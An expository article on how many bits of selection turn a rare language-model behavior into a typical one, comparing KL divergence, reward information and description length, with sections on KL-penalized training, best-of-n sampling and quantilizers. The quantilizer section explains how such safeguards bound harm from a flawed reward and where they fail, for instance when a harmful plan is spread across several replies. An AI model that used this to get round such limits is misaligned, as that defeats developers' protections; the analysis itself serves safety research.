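# How many bits of selection it takes to make an improbable behavior typical of a language model

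## Behaviors, probabilities and bits

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. Further training shifts these probabilities and can make a very rare reply the usual one. A simple estimate from information theory is that this change takes about log₂(1/p) bits of selection, where p is the probability of the behavior before training. A one-in-a-million behavior would therefore take about 20 bits to become typical. Researchers use such arguments to explain why some training methods change a model within a few steps, and to judge how easily someone could bring out an ability that a model rarely shows. However, they use the word "bits" for several different quantities, and the estimate is exact for only one of them.

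### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, around 100,000 entries. Given the text so far, the network computes a score zᵢ for each token i, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it.

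In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) treats answering a question as a reinforcement learning problem with a single step. The whole reply y is the action, and the policy π(y|x) is the probability of that reply given the prompt x. The base policy, π₀, is the model before the training or selection under discussion.

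The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. The probability of a finite reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero. In practice, some replies can't appear, because many systems cut off the least likely tokens before drawing and computer arithmetic rounds extremely small numbers to zero. Others are possible but so unlikely that nobody will ever see them by sampling. For example, a particular reply of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 1 in 100,000, has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. Since almost everything is possible for a language model in this weak sense, we need to know how small p is.

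### What counts as a behavior

A behavior is a set B of replies that count as instances of it, and its probability is the sum over the whole set:

p = π₀(B|x) = Σ π₀(y|x), over all y in B

Suppose a model answers English questions in Latin with probability p = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Any particular Latin reply is far rarer. If there are 2¹⁸⁰ possible Latin replies, each with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, their total probability is 2⁻²⁰. Mistaking the probability of one Latin reply for the probability of answering in Latin would overstate the behavior's rarity by a factor of 2¹⁸⁰.

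The value of p also depends on the prompts. Adding "Reply in Latin" to the question may raise it from 2⁻²⁰ to nearly 1 without any training. An average over many prompts can hide such differences. For example, one prompt in 2²⁰ might be in Latin, and the model might reply in Latin to those prompts and practically never to others. The average is then also about 2⁻²⁰, but the behavior is already typical on the Latin prompts and much rarer than 2⁻²⁰ on the rest.

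The definition of a behavior must also settle borderline cases, such as whether an English answer with a Latin motto counts. In work on mathematical reasoning, the definition often includes a format requirement. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay, mentions attempts that fail only because the model omitted the LaTeX command that draws a box around its answer. If a model solves a problem half the time but draws the box once in 1,000 replies, independently of whether it is right, its success rate is 1 in 2,000, or about 11 bits of rarity, 10 of which come from the box. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) recommend scoring only the answer tokens when measuring a capability, because models learn format quickly and the early gains from it obscure the rest.

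Published baselines show how much the set-up can matter. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports two accuracies for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before further training, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. The accuracy is 76 percent in one group of experiments and 88.2 percent in another, which takes its baselines from earlier work. Differences in prompt format and scoring could account for the gap.

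### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

The surprisal of an event with probability p is log(1/p). It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when the logarithm is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit. A Latin reply in the example has a surprisal of log₂(2²⁰) = 20 bits, or 13.9 nats.

Entropy is surprisal averaged over everything that might happen:

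H = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y))

Surprisal and entropy can differ greatly. If the next reply has a one-in-a-million chance of being in Latin, a "yes" to the question of whether it will be in Latin carries about 20 bits and a "no" carries almost nothing, so the entropy of the question is only about 0.00002 bits. Similarly, a single binary label can supply far more than one bit, although the average over binary labels cannot exceed one bit. Donoway and colleagues discuss the mistaken belief that no binary label can supply more than one bit. They describe a learner who considers m rules equally likely and then sees a label that only one rule predicts, which removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule. With m = 2²⁰, the learner gains 20 bits, but it had given that label a probability of about one in a million, so its expected gain was again about 0.00002 bits.

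The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two policies. It is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, taken over the outputs of the new policy:

KL(π‖π₀) = average, over y drawn from π, of log₂ [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The divergence is zero when the policies agree and grows as the new policy favors replies that are unlikely under the base policy. Suppose a program samples replies from the base policy until it gets one in Latin, and returns that one. Every Latin reply is then 2²⁰ times as probable as under the base policy, so the log-ratio is 20 for each of them and the KL divergence is exactly 20 bits. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the general rule that taking the first sample that falls in a given set produces a divergence equal to minus the log of the set's probability under the base policy. Twenty bits is provably the smallest divergence from the base policy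 for any policy that always answers in Latin.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. In the example, averaging over the base policy's outputs instead would make the divergence infinite, because the new policy never produces the English replies that make up nearly all of the base policy's output. For language models, researchers usually put the new policy first and also average over prompts. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses this average as a proxy for how much a change to the model has damaged its other capabilities.

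### Selection as repeated halving

A simple example illustrates the claim that log₂(1/p) bits of selection make a behavior of probability p typical. Suppose we draw 1,048,576 replies from the base policy and one is in Latin. A rule that discards half of the replies but keeps the Latin one leaves 524,288, and a second such rule leaves 262,144. After 19 halvings the Latin reply is one of two, and after 20 it is the only one left. Each bit of selection halves the total probability, under the base policy, of the replies still allowed, which may not halve the number of different strings. The count is 20 if "typical" means that the behavior's probability is near 1, and 19 if it means that the probability reaches a stated level such as one half.

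Halving the replies makes a behavior more common only if the rule for discarding them favors that behavior. A rule that keeps only replies with an even number of letters discards half of the Latin replies and half of the English ones, so Latin stays as rare as it was. Twenty bits are enough only if each halving keeps the Latin replies and discards only replies in other languages.

This way of measuring selection is older than large language models. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a measure of how powerfully a process, such as a human designer or natural selection, steers toward outcomes it prefers. It requires an ordering of outcomes from worse to better and a measure of the space of outcomes, which can be a simple count if the space is finite. One divides the measure of all outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the measure of the whole space. The base-2 logarithm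 of the reciprocal is the optimization power in bits, so a process with 20 bits of power can hit a target of about one in a million. *Measuring Optimization Power*, published that October, describes the measure as the improbability of an equally preferred outcome under random selection from the space.

For a language model, the outcomes are replies, the base policy supplies the measure, and the wanted behavior is at the top of the ordering. The number of bits depends heavily on the measure. Yudkowsky gives the example of a car, which is very improbable among all possible arrangements of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms, though by that standard even a wooden wagon is an astonishing feat. A page of correct Latin is similarly improbable among random strings of letters, but it may take only 20 bits of selection to get one from a model trained on a lot of Latin. Yudkowsky noted the same effect in people,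 since an obvious solution seems probable to someone who already has a certain level of intelligence and so counts for little.

Readers of both posts objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. One commenter pointed out that exhaustive search is usually the best algorithm if the resources used don't count. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky himself proposed measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. The objection also applies to language models, where the number of bits measures how selective the result is but not the resources used to get it. In best-of-n sampling, for instance, a program draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, and according to OpenAI, reaching 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, takes around 60,000 replies.

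### Three quantities that share a unit

Two kinds of training come up repeatedly in discussions of these bits. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example replies, and the algorithm raises the probability of each of their tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, something scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring replies and lowers that of the others. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

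For any such training run, writers may have one of three things in mind when they count bits:

- KL divergence from the base policy is the amount by which the distribution of replies has moved, in bits per reply.
- Reward information is how much the observed rewards tell the training process about which behavior is wanted. Its formal measure is mutual information: the entropy of the unknown behavior before the rewards arrive, minus the entropy that remains afterwards.
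- Description length is the number of bits needed to write down the change that turns the base model into the adapted one, whether that change is a prompt, a set of training examples or new weights.

The three measures give different numbers even in the Latin example. The KL divergence is 20 bits per reply. If the trainer was equally likely to want any of 1,024 styles of reply, the rewards have to supply 10 bits in total to identify Latin. The instruction "Reply in Latin" has 14 characters, so at 8 bits per character its description length is 112 bits, counted once for all replies.

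The gaps are wider in real training runs. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, keeping its 7.6 billion weights frozen and adjusting only 13 numbers. Fixed random matrices translated these numbers into changes across the network, and accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent. The 13 numbers take up 208 bits, at 16 bits each. Training made three passes over about 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, which gives about 90,000 right-or-wrong rewards. These carry at most about 90,000 bits, more than 400 times what the 13 numbers can hold. Moving from 76 to 91 percent correct requires a KL divergence of at least 0.11 bits per answer, by the formula for two outcomes. The actual divergence may have been much larger, since training can also change the wording and length of answers.

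None of these figures is the definitive number of bits that the improvement took. The 90,000 is an upper limit, and most of the rewards probably repeated information from earlier ones. The 208 bits are enough to describe the change only for someone who already has the base model and the random matrices. The upper limit on reward can also be the smaller figure. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes a run in which about 10,000 math problems, with 32 attempts each, supplied at most 320,000 bits of reward, while the smallest add-on that the company trained for the model had 3 million adjustable parameters.

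### Eliciting and teaching

The number of bits matters most for telling whether training has elicited a capability the model already had or taught it a new one. Donoway and colleagues illustrate elicitation with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all defensible answers. A model that can produce all three may need only one example to determine which kind its user wants. The distinction matters for safety because people with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent capability, whereas teaching a missing one takes more of both. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much training has added with a quantity called excess description length.

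*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that reinforcement learning succeeds when the required change is relatively few bits away from the base model, and that it cannot teach a language from scratch because that would take far too many bits. This puts eliciting a behavior and teaching one on the same scale, measured in bits. A model trained on Latin texts might answer in Latin with probability 2⁻²⁰, and a model trained without any Latin with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ or less. Whether the two cases also differ in kind is disputed. Ordinary testing would not distinguish them, since almost certainly neither model would answer in Latin in a trial of 1,000 prompts.

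## The smallest change that makes a rare behavior common

The estimate of log₂(1/p) bits is a theorem for only one of the three quantities, the KL divergence from the base policy. The theorem gives the smallest divergence at which a behavior can reach a given probability. It holds however the model's replies are changed, whether by an added instruction, a training run or an output filter.

### A lower bound on the divergence

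Let p be the probability of a behavior B under the base policy π₀, and let q be its probability under the new policy π. Then, for any π,

KL(π‖π₀) ≥ q log₂(q/p) + (1−q) log₂((1−q)/(1−p))

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two biased coins, with probabilities q and p of landing heads. The inequality is an instance of the data-processing inequality, by which the divergence between two distributions can't grow when we replace each outcome with a coarser description of it. Here the description records only whether the reply shows the behavior. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same bound for the probability that a model solves a math problem.

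The proof is short. The probability of a Latin reply y is the probability of answering in Latin at all, times the probability of y among Latin replies. The log-ratio for y is therefore

log₂ [π(y)/π₀(y)] = log₂(q/p) + log₂ [π(y|B)/π₀(y|B)]

Replies in other languages split the same way, with 1−q and 1−p in place of q and p. Averaging over the outputs of π gives the right-hand side of the bound plus two more terms. One is q times the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over Latin replies, and the other is 1−q times the KL divergence between their distributions over all other replies. KL divergence is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, so dropping both terms leaves a lower bound.

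The proof also shows which policies meet the bound exactly. They change how often the model answers in Latin, but not the relative frequencies among the Latin replies or among the other replies. If training also makes the Latin replies shorter or more polite, the divergence will be above the minimum.

A simpler form of the bound is easier to remember. The binary entropy H(q) = q log₂(1/q) + (1−q) log₂(1/(1−q)) is the entropy of a coin with bias q, and it is never more than 1 bit. Expanding the logarithms gives

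KL(π‖π₀) ≥ q log₂(1/p) − H(q)

In the Latin example, where p = 2⁻²⁰, the minimum is 9 bits for q = 0.5, about 17.5 bits for q = 0.9 and 20 bits for q = 1.

Halving the pool of replies 19 times also left a policy that answers in Latin half the time, but that policy uses 19 bits, while the minimum for q = 0.5 is 9. After 19 halvings, the surviving non-Latin replies also come from a tiny part of the base distribution, so every output has a log-ratio of 19 bits. The 9-bit policy instead returns a Latin reply half the time and an ordinary reply the other half. Its Latin replies have a log-ratio of 19 bits, but its ordinary replies are half as probable as before, which gives them a log-ratio of −1, so the average is 9.

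These figures are for a single prompt. Over many prompts, the smallest divergence that makes the model always show the behavior is the average of log₂(1/p), which can be much larger than the logarithm of one over the average p. Suppose the base model answers in Latin with probability 2⁻¹⁰ on half of the prompts and 2⁻³⁰ on the rest. Its average rate is about 2⁻¹¹, but a policy that always answers in Latin has an average divergence of at least 20 bits per reply.

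### Conditioning on success

The program that samples until it gets a Latin reply exactly meets the bound for q = 1, which is log₂(1/p) bits. In effect, it sets the probability of every non-Latin reply to zero and divides the probability of each Latin reply by p, which statisticians call conditioning.

Developers approximate this change when they collect a model's successful replies and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Russo (2026) derives the effect on each token in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. The new policy multiplies the token's old probability by the ratio of the chance of eventual success after the token to the chance before it. Over a successful reply, the intermediate chances cancel and the ratios multiply to 1/p. If the first word is "Gratias", the chance of a Latin reply may jump from 2⁻²⁰ to nearly 1, so almost all of the 20 bits come from one token. In a long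 mathematical proof, the chance of success may rise gradually, which spreads the bits over many tokens.

The figure of log₂(1/p) assumes that the reply alone determines success. Luck also matters in Russo's example, where a policy chooses between two options that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. A policy that picks each option half the time succeeds half the time, so a success has a surprisal of 1 bit. But imitating the successes only raises the probability of picking the better option from 0.5 to 0.505, a divergence of about 0.00007 bits. Something similar could happen when a human rater approves replies almost at random.

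### How far a small budget reaches

We can also fix the divergence and ask how common the behavior can become. Suppose the new policy may diverge from the base policy by at most ε. When ε is small and the behavior is rare, the main term in the bound is q log(1/p), so the highest reachable probability is roughly

q ≈ ε / log(1/p)

With a budget of 1 nat (1.44 bits) and p = 10⁻⁶, the approximation gives 1/13.8, or about 7 percent. Solving the full equation gives about 9.5 percent, because it includes the entropy term, which reduces the number of nats needed. So 1.44 bits is enough to take a behavior from one reply in a million to nearly one in ten, although making it appear in every reply takes about 20 bits.

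The reachable probability also falls slowly as the behavior gets rarer. For p = 10⁻¹², the same budget still allows about 4.3 percent.

Russo proves the general pattern for a rare action of probability p among several equally likely common ones. Grouping the common actions into a single outcome reduces the problem to the two coins. If the rare action kept a fixed probability q while p shrank toward zero, the term q log(q/p) would grow without limit and exceed any budget, so q must shrink too. The divergence is then approximately q log(1/p), so q can't be much above ε/log(1/p). A policy that gives the rare action a probability slightly below that stays within the budget once p is small enough, so the ceiling is proportional to 1/log(1/p).

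The result is very different for the chi-squared divergence, which averages (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)² over the base policy's outputs. Squaring makes large ratios add far more to the divergence. Russo shows that the ceiling on the rare action's probability is proportional to √p. With a chi-squared budget of 1, an action of probability 10⁻⁶ can reach about 0.1 percent and one of probability 10⁻¹² only about 0.0001 percent. A unit of chi-squared divergence isn't comparable with a nat, but we can compare how much the ceilings drop. Making the action a million times rarer lowers the ceiling about a thousandfold under a chi-squared budget and by only about half under a KL budget.

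Russo proves that imitating successes exactly solves an optimization problem that limits the chi-squared divergence from the old policy. Among all policies within that limit, the success-conditioned policy has the highest success rate, to a first approximation. The variation in success rates among the actions that the old policy takes determines the limit. If we treat a whole reply as a single action, the chi-squared divergence of the conditioned policy from the old one is 1/p − 1. Always answering in Latin therefore requires a KL divergence of 20 bits and a chi-squared divergence of 1,048,575.

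Reversing the order of the two policies in the KL divergence changes the answer again. Trust Region Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, limits KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the policy before an update. Russo points out that this order penalizes the new policy for dropping what the old policy did, rather than for doing what the old policy rarely did. For a very rare behavior, the smallest divergence in this order is close to ln(1/(1−q)), which doesn't depend on p. A limit of 1 nat lets the behavior's probability rise to about 63 percent, whether it started at one in a million or one in a trillion. Writers differ on which order they call "forward", so checking the formula is safer than relying on the name.

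It also matters whether a KL limit applies to the whole of training or to each update, because the divergences of successive updates don't sum to the final policy's divergence from the base policy. If each update may move the policy up to 1 nat from the previous one, measured as KL(new ‖ previous), a behavior can go from one in a million to 9.5 percent in the first update, about 68 percent in the second and 100 percent in the third. The final policy is then 13.8 nats from the base policy, although no update exceeded 1 nat.

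### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty for divergence from the reward instead of setting a hard limit. The training process then tries to maximize

average reward − b × KL(π‖π₀)

where b is a coefficient that the developers choose and the divergence is in nats. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each reply by an exponential of its reward r(y):

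π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z

Here Z, the average of exp(r(y)/b) under the base policy, makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective is b ln Z − b × KL(π‖π*). Since Z doesn't depend on π, the objective is largest when KL(π‖π*) is zero, so π* is the best policy. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), this solution has a long history in control theory and statistical physics, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

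Suppose the reward is 1 if the reply shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. The probability of every reply in B gains a factor of e^(1/b) relative to all the others, so the odds of the behavior are

q/(1−q) = e^(1/b) × p/(1−p)

For p = 10⁻⁶, the odds become even when e^(1/b) is about a million, which requires b = 1/13.8, or about 0.072. The transition is steep. At b = 0.1 the behavior reaches only about 2 percent, while at b = 0.05 it reaches 99.8 percent. This happens because the minimum divergence rises almost in proportion to q. Raising q by one percentage point adds 0.01 to the average reward and roughly 0.01 × b ln(1/p) to the penalty, so the behavior stays rare when b ln(1/p) is well above 1 and becomes almost universal when it is well below 1.

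*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends choosing a target success rate instead of an opaque coefficient. The odds formula supplies the conversion:

1/b = ln [q/(1−q)] − ln [p/(1−p)]

For p = 10⁻⁶ and a target of 90 percent, b should be about 0.062. No positive b reaches exactly 100 percent, because the best policy always leaves some probability on failures. This policy approaches the conditioned policy as b shrinks, but KL(π*‖conditioned policy) remains infinite for every positive b because the conditioned policy gives failures zero probability.

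The formula assumes that success earns 1 more than failure. If the difference is R, the odds multiply by e^(R/b), so rescaling the rewards changes the multiplier. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, compares several replies to the same prompt and divides their rewards by the standard deviation. At a current success rate of s, the rescaled difference is 1/√(s(1−s)), which is 2 when s is one half and about 1,000 when s is one in a million. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) analyzes repeated GRPO updates with a 0/1 reward and a KL penalty. The success rate converges to a level that depends on the base success rate and the penalty coefficient, and Mroueh proves that this level is always above the base rate.

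The effect of the penalty coefficient also depends on whether the training program adds up the token penalties or, as some do, averages them. The KL divergence of a whole reply is the sum, over positions, of the expected divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses this decomposition to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. If every reply has T tokens, the average is the whole-reply divergence divided by T, so a coefficient of b on the average is equivalent to b/T on the sum. Averaging therefore multiplies the odds by e^(T/b) rather than e^(1/b).

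If the penalty is averaged over tokens and replies are 1,000 tokens long, the coefficient b that brings a one-in-a-million behavior to even odds is about 72, compared with 0.072 when the penalty is summed. Averaging while keeping b at 0.072 would leave almost no penalty, since the behavior's odds would be multiplied by about 10⁶⁰⁰⁰. When replies vary in length, averaging also penalizes the same log-ratio less in a longer reply, so the simple odds formula no longer applies. Published divergences have to be checked for whether they are per token or per reply, since 0.02 nats per token amounts to 20 nats over a 1,000-token reply.

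All of these results describe the best policy for a given objective. They don't guarantee that training will find it, since a model that never happens to answer in Latin never receives the reward for doing so.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling changes the distribution of replies without training the model. If the reward is 1 for the behavior and 0 otherwise, the program fails only when all n replies fail, so its success rate is

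q = 1 − (1−p)ⁿ

If a single reply shows the behavior with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent replies shows it is about np, as long as np is much less than 1. With p = 2⁻²⁰, drawing 2²⁰ replies raises that chance to about 63 percent.

If the program picks at random among equally good replies, it preserves the relative frequencies within each group, so its KL divergence is the minimum possible for its success rate. The best policy under a KL penalty also preserves these frequencies. For a single prompt and a 0/1 reward, the two methods therefore produce the same policy whenever their success rates match. Over many prompts the policies can differ, because a fixed n and a fixed b convert base rates into success rates by different formulas.

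Most papers that report a divergence for best-of-n use another formula, in nats:

log n − (n−1)/n

The figure of around 60,000 replies for 10 nats also comes from this formula. To derive the formula, we rank all possible replies by reward and give each draw a percentile between 0 and 1. The percentiles of ordinary draws are uniform, and the highest of n percentiles has density n uⁿ⁻¹ at u. The average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over that density is log n − (n−1)/n.

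Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which has the higher reward. Best-of-n returns the worse output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the divergence approaches 1 bit from below as n grows, while the formula grows without limit and gives about 8.5 bits for n = 1,000. The formula can't be too low because the percentile determines the reply, so by the data processing inequality the reply's divergence can't exceed the percentile's.

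Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n−1)δ nats if every reply has a different reward and no reply has a probability above δ. This bound is tiny for long replies, because each one is extremely improbable. But it requires the rewards to differ. A 0/1 reward has only two levels, and the formula can then be far too high even if each individual reply is extremely rare. The following table compares the formula with the exact divergence for p = 2⁻²⁰.

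| Replies drawn | Success rate | Exact divergence (bits) | Formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 0.1% | 0.008 | 8.6 |
| 2²⁰ | 63% | 11.7 | 18.6 |
| 2²² | 98% | 19.5 | 20.6 |
| 2³⁰ | nearly 100% | 20.0 | 28.6 |

After drawing 1,024 replies, the program would nearly always return an ordinary one chosen at random, but someone who used the formula to measure selection would conclude that the draws had supplied more than 8 bits toward Latin.

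When rewards take many values, best-of-n and training with a KL limit no longer produce exactly the same policy, but they can come close. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that the two become equivalent for long outputs, under the strong assumption that a model draws each token independently. It also compared the methods numerically on randomly generated distributions, giving both the same KL budget. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two policies never exceeded 0.01 for any n up to 1,000, and with fewer than 10 outputs, it stayed below 0.5.

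Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, weaken the independence assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of tokens before it. The reward must still be a sum of local terms, such as a penalty for each repeated word. For an output of m tokens and a budget of δ nats per token, they set n = exp(mδ) and prove that the divergence between the two policies, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. The total divergence might still increase, but more slowly than m.

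This result gives only limited support for using best-of-n in place of training in practice. At 0.01 nats per token, an output of 1,000 tokens requires about 22,000 samples, and at 0.1 nats per token it requires about 10⁴³. The result also assumes that the reward is a sum of local terms, which excludes a check of the final answer to a math problem. For such a check, the exact match between the two methods on a single prompt is more useful, and it doesn't require long outputs.

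A softer version of best-of-n also connects the two methods. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that draws n replies and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(reward/temperature). As the temperature falls to zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. If the temperature is fixed at b and n grows, it approaches the policy that is best under a KL penalty with coefficient b. Aminian and colleagues found that the softer choice reduces the harm from an inaccurate reward, especially when the reward is a poor guide to what the developers want.

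### Quantilizers

An inaccurate reward is dangerous because the highest-scoring outputs may include harmful ones that the base policy would almost never produce. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the quantilizer to limit this risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the proposal, and Taylor presented it at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction f of a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, instead of taking the best action it can find.

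A quantilizer conditions the base distribution on the top fraction f, so its KL divergence from that distribution is log₂(1/f) bits. If the top fraction is exactly the set of Latin replies, the quantilizer is the same as the policy that samples until it gets a Latin reply. It divides each probability in the top fraction by f and sets the rest to zero. Its distinctive property is therefore that no outcome becomes more than 1/f times as probable as before. Carey (2019) proves this bound in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, including for an outcome that straddles the edge of the fraction, in which case the divergence is slightly below log₂(1/f).

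The limit on each outcome also limits the expected harm. However harmful each action may be, choosing from the top 10 percent causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1 percent causes at most 100 times as much. According to MIRI, quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee.

A KL budget gives a much weaker guarantee because it limits only the average log-ratio. Suppose a harmful reply has a base probability of one in a billion. A quantilizer with f = 2⁻²⁰ can raise that probability to at most about one in a thousand. A policy with a KL budget of 20 bits could produce the harmful reply about 70 percent of the time, because its ordinary replies bring the average log-ratio down.

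Like a quantilizer, best-of-n limits how much more common any kind of reply can become, because the chance that at least one of n draws is of that kind is at most n times the chance for one draw. Best-of-100 therefore can't make any kind of reply more than 100 times as common, however misleading the reward is.

The guarantee depends on how rare harmful replies are under the base policy. If they make up one in a million of its replies, a factor of 2²⁰ (about a million) is enough to make them certain, so the limit offers no protection. Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the reward overestimates true performance, but that either plain optimization or plain imitation gives a better one when the reward underestimates it.

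Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. Each system learned from recorded play and had a flawed reward. In all three environments, the quantilizers achieved a higher true score than systems trained to maximize the flawed reward. But a quantilizer did clearly better than imitating the recordings only for the hopping robot, where it used the top 1 percent. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory provided a guarantee only for pinball, so the experiments support quantilizing as a safeguard against a bad reward more than they confirm the theory.

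Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. MIRI notes in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The factor of 1/f applies to each choice separately. If two replies are drawn independently, each from the top 2⁻²⁰ of the base distribution, a particular pair can become 2⁴⁰ times as probable as before. A harmful plan spread over several replies could therefore become far more likely than the limit for a single reply suggests.

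## How much information rewards and demonstrations supply

The minimum divergence measures how far a policy has to move, but training also requires information about which way to move it. In reinforcement learning, that information comes from the rewards, and it comes very slowly when the behavior is rare and the reward only marks each attempt right or wrong. A single worked example supplies much more information at once, although most of it is about the wording.

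### The entropy of a reward

In each episode, a model attempts a task once and receives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. If the model succeeds with probability p, the reward carries at most H(p) bits on average, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. This limit is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.00002 bits at p = 2⁻²⁰. It is also low when success is nearly certain. A model that succeeds 99 percent of the time gets at most about 0.08 bits per reward on average, the same as a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time.

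The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) gives a short proof of this limit. The model draws each reply from its current policy, so the reply contains no information about what the trainer wants beyond what earlier rewards have supplied. Only the new reward can add information, and by the data-processing inequality, no calculation based on the reply and the reward can increase the amount it adds.

The same proof shows that an update to the model's weights carries no more information about the trainer's wishes than the reward does, even though the update may consist of billions of numbers. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, compute a direction in which to change the weights. This direction depends only on the reply and the current model. The reward determines how far to move along it and whether to move forward or backward.

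Small amounts add up over many episodes. If failures leave the policy unchanged, the first success takes 1/p episodes on average, counting the success itself. Together, these episodes carry at most

H(p)/p = log₂(1/p) + [(1−p)/p] log₂(1/(1−p)) ≈ log₂(1/p) + 1.44

bits, where the approximation holds for small p. In the Latin example, this is 21.4 bits over about a million episodes. The success accounts for 20 of them. Each failure carries only 0.0000014 bits, because failure was almost certain, and the million failures together supply the other 1.4.

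| Success rate | Bits per reward, at most | Average episodes to first success | Total bits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 0.01 | 1,024 | 11.4 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.00002 | 1,048,576 | 21.4 |

The total of 21.4 bits is close to the 20 bits of divergence needed to make the model always answer in Latin, because both counts include the surprisal of a success. But if replies are 1,000 tokens long, the model has to write about a billion tokens to obtain those 21.4 bits.

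The extra 1.4 bits come from treating each episode as independent of earlier ones. Suppose the trainer is equally likely to want any of 2²⁰ behaviors, and the model tries one at random each time. Identifying the trainer's choice takes only 20 bits, so the rewards can't supply 21.4 bits about it. Some attempts repeat earlier failures, and their rewards give no new information. A model that never repeated a failed guess would succeed after about 524,000 attempts on average, and its rewards would supply 20 bits in total.

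### The least information that singles out a behavior

There is also a minimum amount of information that training needs. Suppose the trainer is equally likely to want any of M behaviors, and no reply counts as an instance of more than one of them. Let q be the probability that the trained model's reply shows the wanted behavior. If q is at least 1/M, the mutual information I between the wanted behavior and everything that the training process observed satisfies

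I ≥ q log₂(qM) + (1−q) log₂[(1−q)/(1−1/M)]

The right-hand side is once more the KL divergence between two biased coins, this time with probabilities q and 1/M.

To prove this, we compare the real situation with an imaginary one in which the trainer rewards one behavior but grades the final model on a behavior drawn independently at random. A reply can belong to at most one of the M behaviors, so it passes this random test with probability at most 1/M. The mutual information is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two situations' joint distributions of the graded behavior and the training record. Adding the final reply to the record leaves the divergence unchanged, because the reply depends on the trainer's choice only through the record. If we then keep only whether the reply passed, the divergence can't grow, and it becomes the divergence between the two coins.

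For M = 2²⁰, the minimum equals the divergence in the Latin example, because 1/M replaces p. It rises from 9 bits at q = 0.5 to 20 bits at q = 1.

A reward carries at most 1 bit, so 20 bits require at least 20 episodes. Twenty would be enough if each attempt could test half of the remaining possibilities at once, as in the game of twenty questions. When the behaviors don't overlap, each failed attempt rules out only one of them. Yueksel (2026), in *Verification with Transfer*, shows that finding a k-bit answer with certainty can take 2ᵏ − 1 checks of complete answers, which is 1,048,575 for 20 bits. (The last remaining candidate needs no check.)

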